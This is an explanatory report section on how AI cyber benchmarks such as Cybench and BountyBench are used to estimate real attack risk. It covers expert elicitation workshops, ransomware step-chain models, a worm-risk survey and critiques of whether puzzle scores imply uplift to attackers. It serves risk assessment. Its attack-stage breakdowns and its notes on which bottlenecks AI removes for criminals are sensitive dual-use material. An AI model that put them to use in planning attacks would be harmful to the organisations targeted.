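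Anthropic has also entered Claude in competitions. It values them because they allow comparison with human entrants and because they typically last several days, which tests a model over longer periods than a single puzzle does.

However, competition results are hard to compare over time. Each event has different tasks and opponents, and its tasks are no longer new once it ends. Human teams also use AI. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of participants at another event, the HackYeah CTF Village, used it. If this becomes normal, we will no longer be able to use a model's rank to compare it with unaided people, and First Solve Times from new competitions will no longer measure human effort.

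### BountyBench and the other 12.5%

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, many of whom had worked on Cybench, drew their 40 real vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems. The rewards for discovering them had ranged from $10 to $30,485. The benchmark has three kinds of task, each with its own score:

- In Detect, the model receives the software but no information about the flaw. It has to find one and write an attack that demonstrates it. In most cases a program checks that the attack works on the current version and fails on a repaired one.
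- In Exploit, the model also receives a description of the flaw and has to write a working attack.
- In Patch, the model has to repair the flaw without breaking the rest of the software.

The scores from May 2025 differ greatly between the three:

| System | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
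| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Claude 3.7 exploited two-thirds of the flaws when it had a description of them, but found only one in 20 without a description. The Exploit score therefore more closely reflects the position of an attacker using a flaw that someone else has announced, and the Detect score that of an attacker looking for a zero-day vulnerability. When Zhang, Ji and colleagues told the models only what general type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws the models found rose from $5,855 to $10,275.

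The rewards give information that a percentage leaves out. Claude Code and Codex CLI each found two flaws in the Detect tasks, but Claude Code's were worth $1,350 and Codex CLI's $2,400. A bounty reflects what the software's owners were willing to pay, so it is only a rough guide to the harm an attacker could do with the flaw.

People quote a score of 12.5% for both Cybench and BountyBench, which makes the two results easy to confuse. The Cybench score is from 2024, when GPT-4o solved five of 40 tasks with one attempt at each. The BountyBench score is from 2025, when Codex, running OpenAI's o3 with a high reasoning setting, solved the Detect task for five of 40 bounties with up to three attempts at each. Murray, Quarks and colleagues used the BountyBench score in their risk estimates and acknowledged that the three attempts made it slightly too high for their purposes. They also list 47 Detect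 tasks, not 40, which would make the score 10.6%.

The BountyBench figure doesn't cover exploiting or patching known flaws, which AI systems were already much better at. It also dates from early 2025, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues warned in December of that year that the BountyBench leaderboard lacked results for newer models.

### What a saturated test can still show

A very high Cybench score establishes a minimum level of ability. Mythos Preview can reliably solve at least 35 professional-level puzzles across several areas of security. This and the results from live competitions show that leading models can apply hacking knowledge as well as repeat it.

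A low score can also be informative. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on its own exploitation puzzles and described consistent success on them as probably "a minimum requirement" for meaningful help in cyber operations. By the same reasoning, a small or older model that fails most of Cybench is unlikely to help much with the technical parts of an attack, provided the testers gave it suitable tools and enough attempts. It might still help write phishing messages, which Cybench does not test.

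Cybench barely distinguishes between models near the top of its scale. Opus 4.6 scored 93% and Mythos Preview 100%, and Opus 4.6 also reached 100% after Anthropic corrected its grading. But on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%.

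## How have researchers turned benchmark scores into estimates of attack success?

A Cybench score is the share of puzzles a model has solved, and no data link that share to the chance that a real attack succeeds. Researchers have therefore used expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine numerical judgements from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

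### The pilot of March 2025

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to turn Cybench scores into estimates of attack success in a two-hour online workshop. In the workshop's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group gets into the company's systems, installs malware (malicious software), gains administrator privileges and uses them to steal data or money, or to demand a ransom.

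The researchers asked for the group's chance of success at only one step of this attack, creating and deploying the malware. They chose this step because writing malware is closely related to coding, for which several benchmarks exist. They told the experts that the group's chance without AI was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in a separate study.

The experts then considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each one, they assumed that it was the hardest task the group's AI model could solve, and estimated the group's new chance of success. They also assumed that the group had already completed the earlier steps of the attack and could use all the model's abilities, whatever safeguards its developer had added. The researchers published every individual estimate, and the final ones average out as follows:

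| First Solve Time | What the task involves | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Analysing a malicious script | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | Exploiting a memory flaw in a network tool | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | Getting around restrictions on what a program accepts | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | Escaping from a restricted Python environment | 58% | 33% | 48% |
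| 330 minutes | Getting past a firewall that protects a web application | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The sample was very small. The researchers invited 20 specialists, and seven gave estimates for all five tasks. Two of the seven misunderstood the question, so the researchers excluded their answers. The last three rows of the table therefore describe the views of five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The first two rows also include two people who gave no estimates for the harder tasks.

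From these answers, the researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the group's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Dividing by the baseline gives the uplift:

- For models of early 2025, 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 and 35 ÷ 25 = 1.4.
- For a model that saturates Cybench, 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6 and 65 ÷ 25 = 2.6.

These ratios apply to only one step of the attack. If nothing else about the attack changed, the chance of completing the whole attack would rise in the same proportion, because the chances of the separate steps multiply. But a model that helps with malware might also help with the phishing messages, or attract more groups to this kind of crime, and the pilot did not cover either.

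The higher range was hypothetical when the experts gave it. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview met the condition or came very close.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The two groups' averages for the hardest task fall on either side of the 40% to 65% range. Group A's average of 72% is an uplift of about 2.9, and Group B's average of 38% is an uplift of about 1.5.

The researchers had split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation, and had given both groups the same materials. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would remove a real obstacle. They also thought the hardest tasks came close to the complications of actual malware development.

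Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles. They argued that real malware development is messier because the developer has to handle many connected problems at once, and that few people know how to build a language model into an effective workflow.

Both groups were considering the same hypothetical model, so they mainly disagreed about what criminals lack. A model that is better at solving puzzles would supply missing technical skill, but it would help much less if criminals struggle to make many pieces work together inside a defended network. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the inference gap, and they conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks will not close it. They recommend running uplift trials and combining tests that have different weaknesses.

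The workshop's format may have widened the split. The experts had 15 minutes per task and discussed one another's first estimates before giving a final answer. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus more on whether a task resembled a real network and less on its difficulty. Another lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. With so few people, we cannot tell whether specialists in general hold these two views or whether the result depended on who was in each group.

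Some experts also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because they knew the tasks were getting harder. Others asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. The experts made somewhat different assumptions about these details, which probably explains some of the variation in their estimates.

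### Nine models of whole attacks

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. They built nine risk models, each for a particular type of attacker, attack and target:

| Attacker | Attack | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering an invoice to redirect the payment | Smaller firms and regional banks |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding payment | Smaller organisations with sensitive data |
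| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized companies |
| OC3 | Flooding an online service with traffic until it fails | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of the electricity supply | A regional power distributor |
| OC4 | Sabotage of the electricity supply | A power company covering several states |
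| OC5 | Espionage | A major defence contractor |

The researchers favoured attacks that have been common and dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking power grids. They also left out scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cyber attacks, and a finding that AI increases the risk in most of them partly reflects how the researchers chose them.

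Each model multiplies the four risk factors, from the number of attackers to the harm per success, to give an expected annual loss in dollars. The researchers calculate this loss first for the baseline and then for attackers with AI of a given ability.

### The baseline for ransomware against small companies

The researchers published their baseline model for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies as an example. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people, and the victims have 75 to 250 employees. Each group rents its ransomware from a larger criminal organisation and breaks in through a flaw in a system exposed to the internet. It then locks the victim's files and copies them so that it can also threaten to publish them. It hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

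Nobody has counted these groups, so the researchers started from a broader population and narrowed it down. They assumed that there were 700 ransomware affiliates, the individuals and groups who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and that about 200 of these were ten-person groups. They assumed that 40% of the 200, or 80, attack companies of this size, and that 40% of those 80, or 32, both copy and lock files. Of the 32, 29% get in by exploiting a software flaw, which leaves about ten. Sources gave different figures for the second 40%, and the researchers chose the most directly usable one they had found. More extreme assumptions at each stage lower the estimate to one group or raise it to 40.

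The researchers estimated the number of attempts per year partly from the work each one takes. They assumed that half of all attacks fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. That averages 4.25 person-days, which they rounded up to five. At that rate, six members of a group working full-time on attacks could make six attempts a week. The researchers halved this to about 150 a year, because people have to wait for one another and a small group would struggle to manage so many attacks. Historical data suggested about 350, and they settled on 200.

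| Baseline quantity | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out this attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

For the third factor, the chance of success, the researchers treat an attack as a chain in which every step has to work:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". For example, P(step 2 | step 1) is the chance that step 2 works given that step 1 has worked. An expert estimating a late step can therefore ignore all the attacks that failed earlier. The published baseline chances for the ransomware model are:

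| Step | Chance of success once the attacker reaches it |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% |
| Execution | 50% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% |
| Impact | 80% |
| Extortion | About 30% |

These multiply to about 3.3%. If ten groups each made 200 attempts a year, about 66 attacks would succeed, or six to seven per group. This total is plausible, since the researchers' figures from past cases range from about three to six successes a year per affiliate. However, the researchers also used those cases to estimate the number of attempts, so the agreement is not an independent check.

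The chain also limits how much a better hacking tool can achieve. If AI made the first five steps certain, but victims still paid only 30% of the time, the chance of success would rise from 3.3% to 30%, an efficacy uplift of about nine times. Any further rise would have to come from more victims paying.

The model simplifies real attacks by treating each step in the chain as a complete success or failure and leaving out alternative routes. An attacker may also move between machines several times during one attack, but the expert has to give a single probability for all those moves.

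### Placing a real model on the scale

As in the pilot, the experts estimated each factor for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. To apply these estimates to a real AI model, the researchers had to work out where it belonged on that difficulty scale.

The researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. OpenAI's o3, running in the company's coding tool Codex, solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The researchers then added the ranks in order from the easiest task, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, and stopped before the total passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

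It had actually failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three harder ones. The method credits it for the hard tasks by assuming it solved many easy ones, which is reasonable only if solving the few hard tasks is worth about as much to an attacker as solving the many easy ones.

For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they judged able to solve tasks with First Solve Times up to about 45 minutes. The hardest task within that range that the human experts had considered had a time of 11 minutes. The simulated experts considered more tasks and gave estimates for one of 43 minutes. The human estimates for "current" AI are therefore based on a weaker Cybench performance than the simulated estimates are.

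### Human experts and simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then met online to discuss the results, and each gave a second set of estimates. The process takes so long that the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware attacks on small companies.

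The estimates depended heavily on the experts' views about criminals. Some experts thought AI would bring in few new groups because the main barrier to becoming an affiliate is trust, not skill. The ransomware organisation LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work independently, reusing old ransomware whose code is public. On the number of attempts, some argued that AI could do most of the slow technical work, while others argued that more attacks would attract unwanted attention.

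Extortion was one of the steps they disagreed on most. One argument was that abilities tended to rise together in earlier AI models, so a model that was good at coding was also good at negotiating. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and this can produce models that are excellent at technical work but not much better at writing. If so, a hacking score has become a less reliable guide to a model's other abilities.

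Some experts gave odd answers. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts. They gave it five descriptions of security professionals, such as a malware analyst or a network defence specialist, and asked it to estimate each factor from each professional's point of view. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

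To test this, the researchers ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the human experts had estimated. The two sets of estimates for the chance of success at each step differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of groups, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%.

These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated estimates of attackers, attempts and harm were each 60% below the human ones, their product would be 94% lower. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The researchers conclude that the simulated experts may be systematically underestimating risk, in which case the figures for the other eight scenarios are too low.

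The instructions may have contributed to this, since the description of the network defence specialist included a bias towards "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". The five simulated experts also agreed more than the human experts did, which is unsurprising because they were all the same language model. But the human estimates may be too high. Nobody has measured the true values, so the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree.

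### Combining the estimates

An expert's best guesses cannot simply be multiplied together, because the ranges around them are often lopsided. The most likely number of ransomware groups in the baseline is ten, but the plausible range extends much further above ten than below it, so the average is higher than ten. For quantities like this, Murray, Quarks and colleagues use a curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is:

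Average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If we treat the published low and high estimates as the ends of the range, the average number of groups is (1 + 40 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5, and the average number of attempts per group is (75 + 800 + 500) ÷ 6, or about 229. Multiplying these gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the most likely values alone. The researchers' calculation is more exact because they fit the ends of each curve to the expert's stated confidence.

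They combine the curves by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. It repeats this many times, picking an expert at random each time. The results form a distribution that shows the average loss and how widely the estimates vary.

It matters that all the factors in a round come from one expert, because an expert who expects AI to help criminals a lot will probably expect this at several steps. If the computer mixed answers from different experts, high and low values would often cancel out, and extreme results would look less likely than the experts believe.

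### What the nine models showed

The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI, the best published performance of late 2025 and a hypothetical AI that had saturated both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase. At saturation, the estimates were significantly higher than at the 2025 level.

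The largest contributor to the increases varied by scenario: in some it was the number of attackers, and in others the chance of success or the harm. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts attributed this to limited infrastructure and the danger of being caught.

In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and the espionage case, the estimated risk was lower when attackers used 2025 AI. AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers attribute part of the drop to how they obtained the estimates. The simulated experts often gave a much narrower and more symmetric range than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

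For the number of ransomware groups, for example, a range of 1 to 40 around a best guess of ten gave an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert kept the best guess of ten but narrowed the range to 5 to 15, the average would be (5 + 4 × 10 + 15) ÷ 6, or ten. The estimate would fall by 26%, even though the expert did not expect any groups to stop. If three factors each fell by 26%, the total would fall by about 60%.

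This problem can also hide increases. In several of the other scenarios, narrower ranges lowered some factors while others rose, so the estimate of total uplift may be too low. Comparisons between scenarios are also less reliable, because the effect is largest where the baseline range is most lopsided.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now and consider the results more useful for showing directions and priorities. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. But the experts may not have allowed enough for rare disasters, which could account for much of the expected harm.

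### A survey about computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, took a simpler approach to a narrower problem. Their paper, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, considers malware that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or locks data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

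Both worms used powerful exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) developed by the US National Security Agency and then leaked. The attacks came within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that developing such an exploit is the hard part of making a destructive worm. They define an "elite exploit" as one that works on more than ten million systems, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and does not require the victim to click on anything.

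The researchers started from a hypothetical uplift trial result instead of a benchmark score. They asked respondents to suppose that, with access to the most advanced AI, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Because this condition describes people using AI, respondents did not have to judge what a puzzle score means for an attacker. However, only an actual trial could show whether a new model meets the condition.

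The respondents were cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied.

The researchers estimated the risk in two ways. The first was a model with three parameters: whether a class of attackers could launch a destructive worm, whether at least one of them would want to, and how much damage it would do. For each class, multiplying the first two gives the chance of an attack in a year. The researchers then combine the classes:

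P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

Here p₁ to p₅ are the chances for the five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states. If only two classes posed a threat, with chances of 10% and 20%, the result would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, because it would double-count the cases in which both attack. Multiplying the result by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm.

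The second way was to ask respondents directly about the overall risk. The two methods gave broadly similar pictures:

| Method | Effect if AI meets the condition |
|---|---|
| Risk model | Expected damage from the first major worm rises by about $1 billion to $10 billion a year |
| Direct question about probability | The chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly triples |
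| Direct question about damage | Expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

These figures assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti describe them as guides to the order of magnitude. The sample was small, some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and respondents could not discuss their answers. The researchers also supplied the damage figures for the risk model themselves.

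The survey took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both forecasts now look conservative. They think a model at Mythos Preview's level, released for anyone to download without safeguards, might already meet the condition.

### Would it be better to ask the experts directly?

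All the uplift estimates in the December 2025 study come from the judgement of human or simulated experts. One objection is that researchers could ask experts directly how much a given AI would increase ransomware losses, instead of asking 50 smaller questions and tying each one to a puzzle from one of two benchmarks. Experts answering the direct question could use everything they knew about AI and crime, whereas those estimating the size of a ransom in the December study had to start from an AI's ability to solve cryptography tasks.

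A detailed model can also magnify errors. If an expert overestimates each of the six steps in the ransomware chain, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the harm by 10%, the total will be about 2.4 times too high. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that simple forecasting models usually do as well as complex ones or better, especially when data are scarce. They add that a complex model gives researchers more choices that outsiders will find hard to check.

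Murray, Quarks and colleagues defend the detailed approach by arguing that it lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who doubts the baseline for ransomware can look up the assumption that 40% of the groups both copy and lock files, replace it and see what changes. If an expert says only that losses will double, a critic has no specific assumption to correct. The researchers also want estimates that apply to future AI, which they can get by linking each factor to benchmark tasks that no current model can solve.

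The worm survey weakens this last argument. Its direct questions were also about an AI that did not yet exist, so researchers can ask about future abilities without breaking an attack into steps. But the survey supports the argument about disagreement. Respondents broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The researchers would have missed these disagreements if they had asked only about the overall risk.

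The survey cannot show which method is more accurate. Many of the same people answered both kinds of question after reading the same background material, so similar results are only weak confirmation. Experts in the December study estimated the separate factors but not the total, so that study offers no comparison either.

For a rough estimate of one well-defined threat, asking experts directly takes less work than building a detailed model and is probably no worse. A detailed model is more useful for deciding what to measure next, because it can show which uncertain factor affects the total most. Neither method resolves the disagreement between Groups A and B in the pilot. An expert who sees little connection between solving puzzles and carrying out attacks will expect little uplift from a model with a high Cybench score, whether the question is about one step or the whole attack.

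## Does solving benchmark tasks show that a model would help real attackers?

In the pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, two groups of experts considered the same hacking tasks and gave very different estimates of uplift. They could disagree so widely because several assumptions lie between a test score and an advantage for real attackers. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

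1. The tasks need skills that attacks also need.
2. Success on hard tasks is a sign of wider ability.
3. The ability survives real conditions.
4. Attackers can obtain the model and use it well.
5. Missing skill was what held the attackers back.

All five must hold for a high score to imply substantial uplift. Some are much better supported than others, and the support also depends on the type of attacker.

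### Do the tasks need the skills that attacks need?

Hacking puzzles and real attacks share much of their technical content. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) lists things that attackers have tried to do with AI, including researching published vulnerabilities, breaking into routers and reverse engineering the software that companies use to detect intruders. A model that is good at Cybench's tasks would probably be useful for all three.

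But a correct flag does not always show that the model used the skill being tested. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, audited 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 tasks from four benchmarks. Their software checked the record of each attempt for a real exploit before the flag appeared. It found one for only 62% of the flags recovered on Cybench, the lowest share of the four benchmarks, and for 87% on the benchmark with the highest.

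Models did not necessarily cheat on the other 38% of Cybench flags, because a model can solve some cryptography puzzles in its reasoning, without running an attack that the software could observe. Across the four benchmarks, 127 flags first appeared in the models' reasoning. Human reviewers judged that the models had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine from training. When the researchers counted only flags with a visible exploit, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, but the order of the models on Cybench stayed much the same.

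A more serious objection is that the tasks leave out some of the skills an attacker needs. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary of their work at Google DeepMind, says that existing tests often overlook evasion (hiding from defenders) and persistence (keeping access to a system over time). *CyberPersistBench* (2026) also notes that capturing a flag does not show whether an attacker's access would survive changes to the system. The first premise is therefore sound for finding and exploiting flaws, but weak for much of what comes after.

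### Does success on hard tasks signal wider ability?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues treat the hardest task a model can solve as a stand-in for its overall ability. The general trend supports this approach. AISI reports that models could complete cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience in 2023, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Models also improved at chemistry, biology and software work over this period, so their abilities seem to rise together.

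Individual models can still be much better at some skills than others. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on four groups of skills. It solved 40% of the tasks on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Many public benchmarks concentrate on exploitation, so a score on one of them would have been a poor guide to the model's other skills. The researchers think the model did better at staying hidden partly because those tasks rarely required a long series of perfectly written commands.

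Solving tasks that test skills separately also doesn't show that a model can combine those skills in an attack. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest tasks in the same collection, most of which test one skill at a time, but none of 13 newer tasks that simulate an attack from start to finish. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which reviews AI systems that test defences by attacking them, also concludes that success at single steps does not reliably predict success at whole attacks.

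The gap between solving single steps and completing whole attacks may close with time. Gemini 3 Pro's results date from November 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The two tests differ, so the exact delay is unclear. But the results suggest that evaluators should expect whole attacks fairly soon after models begin to solve the hardest single tasks.

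### Would the ability survive real conditions?

A typical benchmark task is simpler than an operational attack in several ways:

| | Benchmark task | Operational attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Known: recover a secret string | Open: the attacker has to work out what is worth taking and where it is |
| Weakness | Planted, or known to exist | Unknown: the attacker may find nothing usable |
| Size | One machine, or a few | A network with up to thousands of machines |
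| Length | Often a few steps | Dozens of steps over hours, days or weeks |
| Defenders | Absent | Security staff and software may respond |
| Failed attempt | Free: the model can start again | Costly: it may alert the victim or expose the attacker |
| End of the task | The flag appears | The attacker may need access for weeks or months |

Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise the size of real networks, where each machine may have its own settings and weaknesses and the attacker has to decide which to try first. The figures on length are AISI's, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

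The consequences of failure can greatly change an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and each failure carries a 20% chance that defenders discover the attacker and end the operation. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of succeeding and an 18% chance of getting the attacker caught. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is 10 ÷ 28, or about 36%. On a benchmark that allows unlimited retries without penalty, the same model would eventually solve the task almost every time. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

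*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an AI agent that solved 91% to 94% of the tasks across that year's competitions. The agent's developers warn that this does not guarantee similar results against real systems, where opponents adapt during an attack.

However, criminals who want money can often choose their victims, so unlike a model taking a test, they can skip a well-defended company and try the next one. The security practitioner Sanabria (2026) observes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most compromised companies run Microsoft systems on flat networks, which have few internal barriers. The third premise is therefore more plausible for opportunistic crime than for espionage against a closely watched target. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI similarly concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but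 AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Can attackers obtain the model and use it well?

Murray, Quarks and colleagues assume that attackers can use a model's full capabilities. One reason to accept this is that models anyone can download are not far behind the best ones, with AISI putting the gap at four to eight months. In September 2026, the downloadable Chinese model GLM-5.2 sometimes completed a simulated network attack designed by the consulting firm Booz Allen, according to Sanabria's reading of the results.

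Attackers can also get some help from ordinary chatbots. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, put 100 technical requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The requests covered tasks involved in attacks, many of which are also part of legitimate work. The models agreed to help with 90% to 99% of the requests. The researchers concluded that refusals cannot prevent this kind of misuse, because a model that refused such requests would also turn away many honest users.

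An attacker with access to a model may not be able to use it well. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that AI agents still required custom software and a lot of skill in early 2025. Cost may be another barrier. Sanabria criticises the Booz Allen results for leaving out how much each test cost, and suggests that even a five-figure sum might put attackers off.

Both barriers are likely to weaken as tools improve and prices fall. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could complete. A benchmark score for a leading model that its developer has not released widely is therefore better evidence of what attackers will be able to use in several months than of what they can use now. Even a few months' delay can give defenders useful time to find and fix flaws.

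### Was missing skill what held attackers back?

Even a capable model that attackers can easily use may give little uplift if something other than skill limits them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco, support this with the history of phishing.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent phishing messages very cheaply. If writing had been the main obstacle, the number of attacks should have risen sharply. But the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center saw no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which counts phishing attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall. It attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a programme that gave away domain names. The count then stayed roughly stable into 2024.

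The loss of free domain names had a much more visible effect than the arrival of ChatGPT. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing messages was probably not the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. The counts measure only volume, not whether each message fooled more people than before.

Researchers may also have tested the wrong kind of writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. More convincing messages would not help these scammers, and might waste their time by drawing replies from people who will never pay.

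Lukošiūtė and Swanda's broader criticism is that many evaluations treat capability as if it were risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the estimate of how often it will occur. To complete that estimate, the researchers would ask whether AI lowers attackers' costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little expertise and helps them avoid defences. To judge the consequences, they would consider who is likely to use the capability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it increases the number of people who can attack.

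Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this framework to the 100 technical requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. The researchers judged the risk moderate because the chatbots helped people learn and use known techniques faster, but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks or let criminals dramatically expand their operations. Someone who saw only the test results, with high rates of cooperation and about half the answers correct, might have thought the risk was high.

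The researchers based that verdict on their own judgement, since they had no measurements of how attackers would respond. It also applies to chatbots from 2024. The researchers warned that the risk would be considerably higher if freely available AI could automate the later stages of a ransomware attack, because this would save labour and let criminals attack more victims. The same framework could therefore give a much more worrying result for the AI agents of 2026.

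Another objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test many of them and treat high scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Evaluators can do both by running cheap automated tests on many abilities and concentrating the more expensive study of attackers' behaviour on those where scores are rising.

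Swanda later joined Murray, Quarks and colleagues to build their nine risk models. The models partly address the criticism by including the number of attackers and the harm they do, but their estimates still depend on hacking tasks.

### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to deal with the problem by studying attacks before designing the tasks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 real attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyber attacks. The researchers combined these with reports of past incidents and advice from specialists, and selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.

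They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest. For each stage, they considered the time, effort and specialist knowledge it normally takes and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. For instance, finding a zero-day vulnerability can take experts months, so a model that did most of this work would save attackers a lot of time and effort.

The researchers worked with outside partners to build 50 new tasks around these bottlenecks. Some involve exploiting a flaw in a single system, as in Cybench. Others require the model to avoid detection or reach a goal within a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both trivial tasks, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one.

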